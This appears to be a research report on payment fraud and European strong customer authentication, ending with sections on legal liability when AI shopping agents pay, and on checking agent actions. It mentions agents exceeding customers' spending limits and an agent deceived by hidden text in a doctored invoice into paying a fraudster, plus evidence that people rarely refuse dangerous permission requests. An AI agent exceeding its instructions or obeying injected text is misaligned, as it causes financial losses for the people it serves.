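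Again, practice varies. Austrian banks and other providers bore about 40% of transfer losses, while customers in most countries bore more than 80%.

Instant transfers leave less time to notice a scam. In the EU countries with complete data, fraud rose as a share of the number of instant transfers between 2022 and 2024 but fell as a share of their value. The number of instant transfers grew by 98% and the number of fraudulent ones by 175%, while the total value of instant transfers grew by 74% and the value of fraudulent ones by 59%. The average fraudulent transfer therefore became smaller.

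The Federal Reserve Board's survey covers debit cards but not wires or payment apps such as Zelle, so the transatlantic comparison omits the largest category of European fraud and the cases in which American victims have the least legal protection. Britain now requires banks to refund many victims of such scams, which makes it a better test of liability for this kind of fraud.

### How much of the difference SCA caused

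The closest thing to a causal study is Cologgi (2023), *The security of retail payment instruments*, which used reports from more than 500 Italian payment providers between late 2019 and the end of 2021. Cologgi knew of no earlier study with data of this kind. The timing was useful because Italian banks were introducing SCA at different speeds. They used it for 11% of remote card and electronic money payments in 2019 and almost half in 2021. Over the same period, the fraud rate on remote card payments fell by 52%.

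Cologgi then measured how fraud at each provider changed with the value of each type of payment. For domestic cards, a 1% increase in remote payments with SCA was associated with 0.13% more fraud, compared with 0.31% for payments without SCA. The first figure is 58% smaller, and Cologgi concludes that SCA reduces the risk of fraud by about 60%. The method compares each provider with itself over time, so lasting differences between careful and careless providers don't bias the results. It also controls for changes that affected all providers at once, such as the general effects of the pandemic.

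However, those two percentages depend on how common each type of payment is, so they aren't fraud rates. Suppose 30% of payments went through SCA, and every payment had the same chance of fraud with or without it. Increasing the number of payments with SCA by 1% would then increase total fraud by 0.3%, and increasing the number of other payments by 1% would increase it by 0.7%. The first increase is 57% smaller, even though SCA had no effect.

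The actual share of payments with SCA averaged close to 30%. For domestic remote card payments, it was 17% in 2019 and 2020 and rose sharply in 2021. A large part of the 60% estimate may therefore reflect how uncommon SCA was. Cologgi's finding that exempt payments are relatively safe has the same weakness, because exempt payments were even less common than payments with SCA.

The simple fall of 52% avoids this problem, but other improvements probably contributed to it. Banks started authenticating roughly an extra 40% of remote payments, which could have cut fraud by 52% on its own only if those payments were riskier than average and authentication stopped nearly all the fraud in them. Online shopping also changed greatly during the pandemic, and a simple comparison of 2019 with 2021 can't separate the effects of that change from those of SCA.

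Cologgi also estimates that Italians would have lost about €25 million more per year on remote card and electronic money payments if the fraud rate had stayed at its 2019 level. This estimate of SCA's savings depends on the same before-and-after comparison and doesn't subtract the cost of the checks.

Until 2020, France had a remote card fraud rate above 20 basis points, and Hayashi found that the American rate was lower. France made SCA compulsory, and its online card fraud rate had fallen to 12.4 basis points by 2025. American remote debit fraud, with no such requirement in place, was still around 20 basis points in 2023.

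But French remote fraud had been falling since the mid-2010s, before anyone enforced SCA. Hayashi lists several other tools that countries such as France and Australia adopted, including machine learning to score risk and tokens that replace card numbers. Australia's rate also fell, but only from above 20 basis points to 19.2 in 2023. Merchants there use 3-D Secure widely, so the technology evidently doesn't guarantee a fraud rate as low as Europe's.

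Remote payments account for about 5 of the 12 basis points between ordinary American debit cards and European cards. SCA could plausibly have caused some of that part of the gap, but the French trend and the Italian arithmetic both suggest that it didn't cause all of it. A precise estimate would need better evidence, such as a comparison of similar payments just above and just below the €30 limit for low-value purchases. Even that comparison could be skewed, because criminals who know the limit would choose amounts below it.

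Making one kind of payment safer can also push fraud elsewhere. Chip cards made European shops safer but led criminals to attack remote payments and regions without chips (Banque de France, 2023). SCA may similarly have pushed criminals toward scams. In France, card fraud fell to a record low of 4.7 basis points in 2025, but the total value of payment fraud still rose by 3.8%, to €1.2 billion (OSMP, 2026). Scams might have grown anyway, so we can't tell from these figures how many criminals switched. If some did, the fall in card fraud overstates how much money SCA saved.

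## Sales lost to authentication and to wrongly refused payments

The estimate that lower fraud saved Italians about €25 million a year leaves out honest customers who gave up at the new checks. Merchants' figures for these customers range from 2% of sales to more than a third of payments, largely because the figures measure different things.

Suppose 100 honest buyers reach a shoe shop's payment page. A few close the bank's authentication window because they find it confusing or don't trust it. Others can't authenticate because the text message never arrives or the bank's server times out. Others pass authentication, but the issuer refuses the payment because it looks like fraud (a false decline). Many of the buyers whose payments fail still get their shoes by trying again, switching to PayPal or driving to a shop. A "failure rate" can include all of these people, but the shop loses a sale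 only if the buyer never comes back to it.

### From failed attempts to lost sales

The minutes of a September 2022 web standards meeting, W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2022), record figures from Dean Jordaan, who ran Microsoft's European authentication programme. He said that about a quarter of first attempts to authenticate on the web failed in the EU and UK. Buyers abandoned 12% of web authentications, so roughly half of the failures probably had some other cause.

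Some of those customers succeeded on a second attempt or changed payment method, and Microsoft's PayPal volume rose. To find the net effect, Microsoft compared its historical trends for cards and PayPal. It concluded that it had lost 2–4% of conversions to strong customer authentication (SCA), though the loss had since shrunk slightly.

A failure rate of about 25% therefore corresponded to a loss of only 2–4%. Even that estimate may be too high, because a customer who gives up on a card and uses PayPal makes cards look worse and PayPal look better, although Microsoft still makes the sale. But PayPal also had to apply SCA in Europe, so the comparison may miss some losses.

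French data also suggest that buyers switch. Since 2024, French issuers have applied a limit of €500 per shop in any 24 hours to most payments in which the customer gives a card number by phone or mail. According to the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), the value of phone and mail payments fell by 21% in 2025, probably because customers moved to other ways of paying. Fraud on these payments fell by only 7%, so the fraud rate rose from 27.1 to 32.2 basis points.

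### The 2021 introduction and more recent results

The most alarming estimates came from companies with a commercial interest. Stripe's *SCA study forecasts €57 billion loss in economic activity in Europe* appeared about three months before SCA took effect. Stripe is a payment processor, and its customers were the online businesses that would have to comply. According to Finextra's *New Strong Customer Authentication rules could cost Europe EUR57bn*, the research firm 451 Research had surveyed 500 payment professionals and 1,000 consumers in five countries. The forecast was based on surveys and didn't measure actual sales.

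CMSPI, a consultancy that advises merchants, tested payments as enforcement approached and argued that merchants needed more time. The Paypers' *SCA for PSD2 could cost merchants more than EUR 100 bln* reports that buyers abandoned 25% of the test payments and that 35% failed once technical errors and refusals were included. The Paypers' *CMSPI releases its SCA Economic Impact Assessment for September 2021* (2021) reports that CMSPI's estimated failure rate was 29% by that month, and that CMSPI extrapolated this to €90 billion of sales "at risk" over a year.

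If the failures in CMSPI's figures had led to lost sales at the same rate as Microsoft's, the €90 billion would fall to between €7 billion and €14 billion. This adjustment is crude, because Microsoft's customers may be more persistent than most, but it shows that the total depends heavily on what buyers do after a failure.

Many failures in this period also happened because banks weren't ready. The trade body EMA (2022) cites data from one card network showing that, in the first half of 2021, about 22% of payments in browsers and up to 53% of those in apps failed when the issuer asked for authentication. Jordaan reported in *Microsoft SCA Testing Results* that some issuers in Spain and Estonia hadn't yet enabled SCA and that many others relied on Visa or Mastercard to stand in for them. He also hoped that sharing such results would help merchants win a delay in enforcement. Merchants had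 a reason to publicize bad results, but they also wanted better data. In April 2021, retail bodies used EuroCommerce's *Retail Joint Letter on measuring the impact of SCA* (2021) to complain to the EBA about a lack of information on SCA's performance and costs.

More recent figures come from Ravelin's *Global Payments Report 2026*. Ravelin sells fraud-prevention software, and its averages cover January to July of each year:

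| 3-D Secure results | Europe, 2024 | Europe, 2025 | North America, 2024 | North America, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentications that succeeded | 82% | 83% | 61% | 85% |
| Challenges that succeeded | 73% | 75% | 84% | 85% |
| Frictionless rate | 66% | 62% | 60% | 54% |

European results barely changed between 2024 and 2025, so early implementation problems are no longer a good explanation for the failures. If these averages can be combined, roughly 7–10% of European authentications failed at a challenge, and a similar share failed without being challenged. Few of the people who failed can have been thieves. Even if attempted fraud were ten times as common as successful fraud, those attempts would make up only about 1% of remote card payments.

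The net loss may still be small. Forter's *EMEA Research Report* (2026) describes a clothing merchant that raised its exemption rate from 2.5% to 93% and completed 1.7% more purchases. Forter sells software that helps merchants do this, so it has a reason to choose flattering examples. Forter puts the gain at 1–7% among the merchants that handle authentication best. Microsoft's estimate of 2–4% is within that range.

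India also requires a second factor. Jordaan couldn't compare results there, because Microsoft hadn't added UPI, India's instant payment system.

### Honest customers whom fraud scoring turns away

A market without compulsory authentication also loses legitimate sales. American issuers and shops rely heavily on automated fraud scores, and a buyer with a bad score may be refused without a chance to prove who they are.

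In the earlier example of a $60 debit purchase, the American issuer gained by refusing orders with more than about a one in 250 chance of fraud. Suppose it refuses 1,000 orders that each have a one in 100 chance. It stops ten thieves and turns away 990 honest customers. The issuer avoids $600 of fraud and gives up about $240 in fees, so it gains about $360. The shop, which makes $12 on each pair, could lose almost $12,000 in profit, although some of the 990 will pay with another card.

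American fraud rates count only the fraud that remains after these refusals, so a country's fraud rate can fall because more legitimate purchases are refused. Europe had the same problem before SCA. CMSPI estimated that false declines cost European retailers more than €20 billion a year in online sales, not counting SCA's effects, according to The Paypers' *CMSPI releases SCA Economic Impact Assessment August 2021 analysis* (2021). This estimate also comes from a firm that merchants pay for advice.

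False declines are hard to measure because a refused order never becomes a chargeback, so nobody learns whether the buyer was honest. An issuer could find out by approving a small random sample of the orders it would normally refuse and seeing how many turn out to be fraudulent. Similarly, Microsoft sometimes asks the issuer to approve a payment even though the buyer failed to authenticate, because, according to Jordaan, most of these buyers are ordinary customers who couldn't complete the check.

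Authentication should reduce false declines by giving the issuer better evidence. Microsoft found that issuers approved more payments after a successful authentication, but not enough to make up for the buyers who dropped out. The comparison is also biased, because people who pass a challenge were probably safer customers to begin with.

Stripe avoided that bias by running controlled tests. The payments consultancy Glenbrook reports that in these tests, 3-D Secure lowered approval rates compared with similar payments that had no extra authentication, which Glenbrook found surprising. Glenbrook also notes that very few American online purchases use 3-D Secure. One possible explanation is that American issuers have too little experience with authenticated payments to trust them more. The result might not hold in Europe.

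### When a merchant loses more than it saves

The earlier break-even rule also applies to a shop's total sales. Suppose authentication cuts a shop's fraud by 9 basis points, saving it 9 cents per €100 of sales. If the shop keeps 20% of each sale as profit, losing 45 cents of sales costs it 9 cents. Authentication therefore loses the shop money if it drives away more than 0.45% of sales. At Microsoft's figure of 2–4%, the shop would lose 40 to 80 cents of profit per €100 of sales to save 9 cents.

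To find the break-even point for any shop, divide the reduction in fraud by the profit margin:

| Profit margin | Share of sales whose loss cancels the 9-cent saving |
|---|---|
| 5% (such as a grocer) | 1.8% |
| 20% (such as a shoe shop) | 0.45% |
| 80% (such as a software company) | 0.11% |

The table somewhat overstates the benefit of authentication. When a thief takes €100 shoes, the shop loses only the €80 it paid for them, unless it could have sold the same pair to someone else. With a loss of €80, the saving is 7.2 cents, and the shop breaks even if authentication loses it 0.36% of sales. A software company loses almost nothing when a thief downloads a copy, apart from fees and penalties, so it has even less reason to authenticate its customers.

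The liability shift works in the other direction, because the issuer normally bears the loss from fraud that gets past authentication. If this fraud amounts to another 9 basis points, the shop saves 18 cents per €100 and can afford to lose 0.9% of its sales. That is less than half of Microsoft's lowest estimate, which helps explain why merchants campaigned against a rule that protected them from fraud.

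### Why the balance is different for society

When a buyer's payment fails at one shoe shop and they buy the same shoes from another, the second shop gains the €20 that the first loses, and society loses only the buyer's time. A lost sale counts fully as a social loss only if the buyer never makes the purchase elsewhere.

A study for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and the consultancy VVA (2023) estimated that strong customer authentication (SCA) caused up to €33.5 billion in failed transactions. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023) says this value "is not a cost", because only a small part of it, such as the profit on those sales, was a real loss. It also considers it reasonable to assume that most of the purchases happened anyway, in physical shops or with another means of payment.

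Whether strong customer authentication looks worthwhile depends heavily on the assumed share of failed purchases that were never completed anywhere. The Commission values the reduction in fraud at about €0.9 billion a year. At a 20% profit margin, lost profits would cancel that saving if the share were about 13%. Lost profits would be about €335 million if the share were 5%, and about €3.4 billion if it were 50%.

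Visa cites research in which 25–26% of people who abandoned an online purchase later bought through another site or means. But that figure covers everyone who abandons a shopping cart, including people who were only browsing. Someone who has entered their card details probably wants the product more.

Other parts of the Commission's comparison are also uncertain. The Commission counts the failed sales as a one-off cost, but Ravelin's 2025 figures suggest that many authentications still fail every year. The fraud saving is for 2020, before SCA was fully enforced for online card payments, so it may have grown since. Banks, merchants and other firms also spent an estimated €5 billion on introducing SCA, more than five times the 2020 saving.

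A shop's own calculation leaves out the time lost by buyers who pass the check. CMSPI claimed that authentication added one to two minutes to a purchase. If a buyer's time is worth €12 an hour, one minute costs 20 cents, more than twice the 9 cents of fraud prevented on a €100 order. A ten-second check in a bank app would cost the buyer about 3 cents, so the cost depends heavily on how the check is designed.

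The other group is the victims of fraud. A cardholder has to notice the charge, report it and wait for a new card, and may bear some of the loss. The issuer has to investigate. A shop that accepts stolen cards also makes card theft more profitable, which harms people who have never bought anything there. These harms can make a check worthwhile for society even when the shop would rather skip it.

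SCA also burdens some customers more than others. The Commission's evaluation warns that smartphone authentication has shut some people out of online payments, and that elderly customers and people with certain disabilities are among those at risk. A customer who can't complete the check at one shop will probably have the same trouble at the next, so these sales are less likely to move elsewhere.

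A compulsory authentication rule may therefore have different effects from a trial at one shop. While competitors don't authenticate, a frustrated buyer can easily go to one of them. Once every shop has to authenticate, each shop loses fewer customers to rivals, but a larger share of the remaining lost sales may be purchases that never happen at any shop.

### Putting the checks where the fraud is

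Risk-based exemptions are meant to prevent as much fraud as possible for each lost sale. Suppose our shoe shop receives 10,000 orders of €100, including 12 from thieves. A challenge stops three-quarters of the thieves but drives away 2% of honest buyers, each of whom would have brought in €20 of profit. The shop's fraud score flags 1,000 orders as risky, including eight of the 12 from thieves.

| Orders the shop challenges | Fraud prevented | Honest sales lost | Net effect on the shop |
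|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | €900 | About 200 | −€3,100 |
| Only the 1,000 risky ones | €600 | About 20 | +€200 |

Challenging the other 9,000 orders would prevent only €300 more fraud and lose the shop another 180 sales. The shop would do much better to exempt those orders, if the law allows it.

British banks made more use of this approach. They challenged 28% of Microsoft's web payments, while banks in the EU challenged 68%. Jordaan said the British regulator had allowed banks to take a more "commonsense" view of their obligations. The banks approved orders that were clearly safe, refused those that were probably fraudulent, and challenged the uncertain ones. Challenged buyers succeeded about as often in the UK as in France, so the UK's better results came from challenging fewer people. To judge whether this was worthwhile, we would also need to know how much extra fraud it allowed.

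Better information can also reduce challenges. French issuers approve more exemptions when shops send them richer data through 3-D Secure, according to Stripe's *The conversion paradox*. But Jordaan said very few issuers had introduced lists of trusted beneficiaries.

As noted earlier, French payments exempted within 3-D Secure have less fraud than authenticated ones. The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement puts fraud on domestic exempted payments at 3 basis points in 2025, so authenticating them could have saved at most 3 cents per €100. A shop with a 20% margin would lose money if authentication drove away more than 0.15% of these sales.

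France has been much stricter with payments outside 3-D Secure. Since January 2026, it has in effect banned those that don't meet the observatory's security recommendations when the shop's bank is in the European Economic Area. Issuers must refuse these payments if they total more than one cent at one shop in 24 hours. The fraud rate on domestic payments that used neither 3-D Secure nor SCA had already fallen from 18 to 13 basis points in 2025, as the observatory tightened its limits.

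A low fraud rate on exempt payments shows that banks chose safe ones to exempt, but not that they challenged the right number of the others. A randomized trial would be better evidence. A bank could challenge a random 5% of the payments it normally exempts and, where the law allows, exempt a random 5% of those it normally challenges. It would then compare fraud and completed purchases with and without a challenge, including purchases completed on a retry or with another payment method. If the exemptions work well, challenges should prevent far more fraud per lost sale among the payments the bank normally challenges than among those it normally exempts.

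Microsoft began doing part of this in September 2019, by sending a small random share of its European payments for authentication without requesting any exemptions. Jordaan reported how many buyers succeeded, how long they took and how often issuers approved the payments, but his summary didn't cover fraud. A trial that measured fraud would have to be large, because if three in 10,000 exempt payments are fraudulent, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about 30 cases.

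## Whether a payment made by an AI agent counts as authorized

Refund rights in the EU, Britain and the United States depend heavily on whether the customer authorized the payment. Lawmakers wrote these rules for people who make their own payments, so it's often unclear how they apply when software makes the payment.

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy running shoes for no more than €80. In the easy case, it buys a suitable pair for €60. In a harder case, it misreads a listing and pays €180. In the hardest case, hidden text in the doctored invoice from RUSI's commentary leads a small firm's agent to send £800 to a fraudster. The table shows how current law would most likely treat each case, though no court appears to have decided one yet.

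| What the agent does | EU | UK | US, consumer's bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys what the customer asked for | Authorized, but the payer must still authenticate unless an exemption applies | Same as the EU | Authorized |
| Exceeds its instructions | Probably unauthorized if the limit was part of the consent given to the bank | Same as the EU | Disputed, but probably the customer's loss |
| Pays a false invoice | Depends on what the consent covered | May fall between two refund schemes | Disputed |

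### Consent in advance, authentication at the time

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, consent under PSD2 can cover a series of payments, and the directive leaves the form of that consent to the contract between the customer and the provider. A customer could therefore agree with their bank that an agent may spend up to €80 on shoes, without reviewing the purchase.

Consenting in advance doesn't remove the duty to authenticate. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) points out that strong customer authentication (SCA) assumes a human who enters a PIN, gives a fingerprint or responds to a notification. No current UK or EU rule explicitly provides for authentication without a human. The customer could give the agent their password and let it read the codes sent to their phone, but PSD2 requires payers to keep these credentials safe. If something went wrong, the bank could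 argue that sharing them was gross negligence and try to make the customer bear the whole loss.

In the simplest lawful arrangement, the agent fills the basket and stops, and the customer approves the purchase of the €60 pair of shoes in their bank's app. This works well for a single purchase, but not for an agent that makes thousands of them.

If a bank wrongly skips strong customer authentication, a customer who wanted a pair of €60 shoes and received them has still consented to the payment, so they have no claim to a refund.

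### Why an agent's purchase isn't merchant-initiated

Merchant-initiated transactions (MITs) don't need SCA each time, so it's tempting to put agent purchases in that category. Berryman argues that this won't work under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation (PSR). He gives three reasons, based on the position that the Council adopted in October 2026:

- A customer who says "buy me this" has triggered the payment, so the merchant hasn't.
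- Under Article 3(67), the customer must give the mandate to the payee, under an agreement between the two of them. Someone who uses a shopping agent typically gives the mandate to the agent instead.
- Article 91(2) lifts the SCA requirement only if the payer has no interaction or involvement at all.

The point about the mandate is the strongest. Suppose an office manager tells an agent to buy coffee whenever supplies run low, from whichever shop is cheapest. When the agent orders coffee three weeks later, it's debatable whether the manager triggered that payment or was involved in it. But the manager clearly has no agreement with the shop, which neither the manager nor the agent had chosen at the time of the instruction.

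According to Berryman, the definition of a merchant-initiated transaction is the same in substance as in the earlier compromise text, so it may well remain in the final law. Until then, there is more room for argument because PSD2 doesn't define the term.

The customer can still give a standing mandate directly to a merchant. Berryman reads Article 91(3) as requiring the customer to authenticate if they set up the mandate remotely and their provider is involved. The office could give one coffee company permission to charge the office's card for each order, and the agent would only decide when to order. However, the agent couldn't switch to a cheaper shop without a new mandate, and comparing shops is a large part of what makes an agent useful.

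A company that runs shopping agents might avoid this problem by becoming the seller. It would buy the coffee from the cheapest shop and resell it to the office under a single mandate. That seems to fit Berryman's reading, but the company would have to handle refunds and chargebacks like any other merchant.

Exemptions from SCA are also available, but most suit agents poorly. The low-value exemption covers only a few payments in a row, so an agent making 10,000 small purchases a day would still need its owner to authenticate more than a thousand times a day. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, also considers the existing exemptions a limited alternative.

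Transaction risk analysis (TRA) allows larger payments, but not if the provider detects unusual behaviour or an unusual device. Freshfields notes that fraud systems often treat a rapid burst of payment requests as a sign of a compromised account, and that agents can produce such bursts legitimately. A bank would need to recognize the agent to distinguish its requests from fraud. Lists of trusted beneficiaries suit agents better because the customer chooses the payees in advance, but the customer's bank has to offer them.

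### When the agent gets it wrong in Europe

Taylor Wessing considers a purchase outside the customer's criteria generally unauthorized, even if the agent misread the price or hallucinated. The provider that enabled the customer to use the agent would then have to refund the €180. Such a provider should usually exist, because a company that initiates payments for customers in the EU generally needs a licence or a licensed partner.

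The customer's position is weaker if they log an outside agent into their account without telling the bank. They set their €80 limit in a chat with the AI company's agent, and the bank never agreed to it. The bank could argue that it received consent in the form its contract requires. The customer could reply that the bank has to prove authorization, and that under PSD2 a record of the account being used isn't necessarily enough.

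The false invoice is a harder case because the owner's instructions didn't clearly forbid the payment. Even when no agent is involved, EU countries disagree about whether a deceived customer has authorized a transfer. *Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, a law journal article comparing their case law, finds that courts interpret the same directive inconsistently.

The owner of a deceived agent arguably has a better claim than someone who fell for the invoice personally, because a person who types in the fraudster's account number has chosen to pay that account, while the agent's owner never saw it. But the owner did choose to let the agent read the supplier's emails and act on them. If the owner let it decide where to send the money, the bank can argue that the payment was within the agent's authority.

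### Britain's two refund schemes

Britain's rules on consent and SCA resemble the EU's because they began as Britain's version of PSD2. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 also let a customer consent in advance, and banks must refund payments the customer didn't authorize. Since October 2024, banks have also had to reimburse many victims of authorized push payment (APP) fraud. The reimbursement scheme covers very small businesses, so the firm in the invoice example would qualify as a customer.

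RUSI explains why the two schemes might not cover the £800 in its example. The bank could refuse an ordinary refund because the owner knowingly gave the agent authority to pay invoices. If the owner then claimed under the APP scheme, the bank could argue that the fraudster had deceived only software, not a "consumer" as the definition requires.

Whether the payment was authorized depends largely on how much freedom the owner gave the agent. RUSI distinguishes between permission to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details and wider discretion to choose recipients. If the owner allowed payments only to verified accounts, the £800 payment was outside that consent, and the owner has a good claim to an ordinary refund. If the agent had wider discretion, the payment looks authorized, and the claim depends on whether the fraudster deceived a consumer.

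The owner could reasonably reply that a small business can be a company, and that a company can be deceived only through the people or systems that act for it. Treating the agent as one of those systems would fit the scheme's purpose, but the rules don't cover whether it counts as one.

RUSI's other example shows how arbitrary the gap could be. The shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its website closed. Fraudsters set up copies of the site, and by June ChatGPT was including some of them in its answers to shopping queries. A customer who followed such a link and paid by bank transfer would have been personally deceived. If the customer's agent had found the site and made the payment instead, the bank could argue that only the agent was deceived.

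Freshfields suggests that regulators might allocate losses from agent fraud by analogy with the APP scheme. The customer's bank would then usually refund the customer, up to £85,000, and split the cost equally with the receiving bank. Each bank would lose £400 on the false invoice. Freshfields warns that banks' total exposure could be large because agents can make payments so quickly. Pinsent Masons thinks regulators will probably have to extend the scheme explicitly to agents that criminals manipulate through hidden instructions or product listings.

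### The American exclusion for shared access

In the United States, the debate is mainly about one exclusion in Regulation E. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that doesn't benefit the consumer. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished the access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. An access device is a card, code or other means of access to the account that the consumer can use to make transfers.

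The exclusion was written with people in mind. The official commentary, *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, gives the example of a family member. If someone lends their debit card to a cousin to buy $50 of groceries, and the cousin buys a $2,000 television, the cardholder bears the whole loss. Protecting the bank makes sense because it can't know what the cousin promised.

If an AI agent is treated like a person to whom the customer gave their login, the customer has no refund right when the agent exceeds its instructions. Goodwin, a law firm that advises financial technology companies, takes this view in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). The firm considers it largely settled that a customer who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows. The main exceptions are when the customer has revoked the permission or the bank has breached its own security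 procedures.

The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw is much less confident in *New Reg E Liability* (2026), where it warns banks that they may be taking on liability for agents' mistakes without realizing it. It asks whether the consumer has really authorized an agent's transaction, and notes that Regulation E also requires banks to correct "incorrect" transfers. But that might not help the shoe buyer, because a bank that sent exactly what the agent requested could say its own transfer was correct.

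The customer's most obvious argument is that software isn't a person. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) defines a person as "a natural person or an organization", which doesn't include an AI model. The bank could answer that the customer gave the login to the company running the agent, which is an organization. That answer is weaker if the customer runs the agent on their own computer and no company receives the login.

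But winning this argument could defeat the customer's own claim, because a transfer is unauthorized only if "a person other than the consumer" starts it. If the agent isn't a person and no company was involved, the bank can say the customer made the payment with a tool, like someone who enters the wrong amount when setting up an automatic payment. A customer whose agent overspends has a difficult case on either view.

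If a fraudster deceives the agent, the customer may have a stronger case. They can argue that the fraudster started the transfer, like a thief who uses a stolen password, and that they never gave the fraudster any access. The bank would reply that the fraudster only sent an email and the customer's own agent made the payment. American law generally treats a transfer as authorized when a human falls for a false invoice, so the bank could ask why a payment by software should be treated differently.

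Card networks are introducing tokens that might change the answer. These are substitute card numbers that only the agent can use, within limits the customer sets. A token that the customer can't use may not fit the definition of an access device. If it doesn't, a court would have to ask whether the agent had actual authority to make the payment, not only whether the customer shared a login.

A company that supplies AI agents might itself owe refunds. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explains that "financial institutions" under Regulation E include any firm that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic fund transfers. A company that gives customers its own payment credential for an agent to use could fit that description.

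### Credit cards and business accounts

The test is different for credit cards, which fall under Regulation Z. According to Goodwin, a payment is authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. The customer with the overpriced shoes might recover the money this way, and the shop would usually bear the loss.

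That gives customers who dislike the agent's choice a reason to describe their complaint as a delivery problem. The shop never saw the instructions, so it can't easily show that the agent followed them. Goodwin says large merchants can make the agent company accept this risk in a contract, but small ones are less likely to have the bargaining power.

In the United States, neither regulation would cover the invoice example, because a business owns the account. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the business would normally lose the money if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure, largely regardless of whether the business's consent covered the fraudster's account.

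### Banks respond with blocks and new contract terms

Large American banks are moving to restrict outside AI agents before courts settle these questions. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or transact, although customers can share read-only data with certain providers. Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan also said it would block outside agents.

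Besides fraud, banks worry that agents could move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more interest. Albu cites an estimate from the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that paying 3% on non-interest-bearing deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, but officials think the law may need clarifying.

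Banks have changed their contracts too. Wells Fargo has treated an agent's actions as the customer's own since 24 November 2026, according to *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026). *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that banks are telling customers they are responsible if an agent makes a mistake or gets hacked.

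Banks may not be able to enforce these terms in full. Consumers can't waive their protections under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so a contract can't turn an unauthorized transfer into an authorized one. If a hacker steals a login from an agent, the customer can argue that they never gave the hacker access, whatever the contract says. Banks can rely on the terms more safely where the exclusion already applies, but the terms may discourage customers from filing claims even where it doesn't.

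California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits.

For now, the most specific new rules come from the card networks. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that provide agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance. A company that complies will probably avoid network fines, but a customer can still sue it for exceeding its authority.

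### Proving what the customer allowed

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) covers a November discussion at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large American banks. One problem was that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. In the shoe example, the bank sees a €180 payment to a shoe shop but not the €80 limit, and it may not know that an agent was involved. Digital Transactions (2026) reports that the U.S. Payments Forum, a trade group, is concerned about how firms can recognize transactions made by agents.

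Under both PSD2 and Regulation E, the bank generally has to prove that a payment was authorized, while the AI company is likely to hold the record of the customer's instructions to the agent. A bank that can't obtain the record may have to refund a customer who is lying about the limit they set. But if Regulation E's exclusion for shared access covers agents, the bank needs to prove only that the customer handed over the login, whatever the instructions were.

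Six banks have therefore called for agent purchases to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked for, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). In *Agentic Payments* (2026), Osborne Clarke expects European disputes to focus on whether the user authorized the specific payee, amount and timing. It recommends recording who gave consent, what limits applied, whether the customer authenticated and what the agent did. Goodwin adds that the record has to show what the customer reviewed, so a voice prompt or a ticked box isn't enough.

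A good record of the instructions would settle the shoe dispute, since it would show the €80 limit. It would help less when the instructions leave something out. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the traveller set but allows only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. People could agree on what the traveller said but disagree about whether it implied that the ticket had to be usable. An instruction to "pay routine invoices" raises the same problem, unless the owner also specified which accounts the agent could pay.

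Detailed records also create a privacy problem. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* notes that decision logs may reveal a customer's spending habits or financial difficulties, so firms have to keep enough to show who was responsible without building an uncontrolled store of sensitive data.

A New York enforcement attorney on the November panel argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That would give the companies best able to change the software a reason to keep it within its limits. Existing contracts may instead let AI providers avoid the loss. Ashfords, a British law firm, warns that the AI company, the wallet, the bank and the merchant may each describe themselves as a limited technical intermediary. A customer could then prove that the agent exceeded its limits and still find that each company's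 contract assigns responsibility to someone else.

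## Checking an AI agent's actions before they take effect

If a customer sets an €80 limit and an AI agent buys €180 shoes, a record of the limit can settle the dispute afterwards. Checking the price against the limit before the purchase would prevent the dispute.

The obvious way to check an agent's actions before they take effect is to have a person review each one. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each review takes 15 seconds, the reviews take about 42 hours, more than a full day's work for five people. At two seconds each, one person could finish in under six hours, but wouldn't have time to compare an account number with the one on file.

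The customer can also sign a mandate once that states what the agent may do and within what limits, or software can test each action against fixed limits, such as a list of approved payees. Real systems often combine the two, because a mandate does little to restrain an agent unless something checks each action against it.

### How closely people read permission requests

Users approve 97% of the permission requests they see in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so someone who read every one might approve nearly as many, and the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

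Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 of them for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

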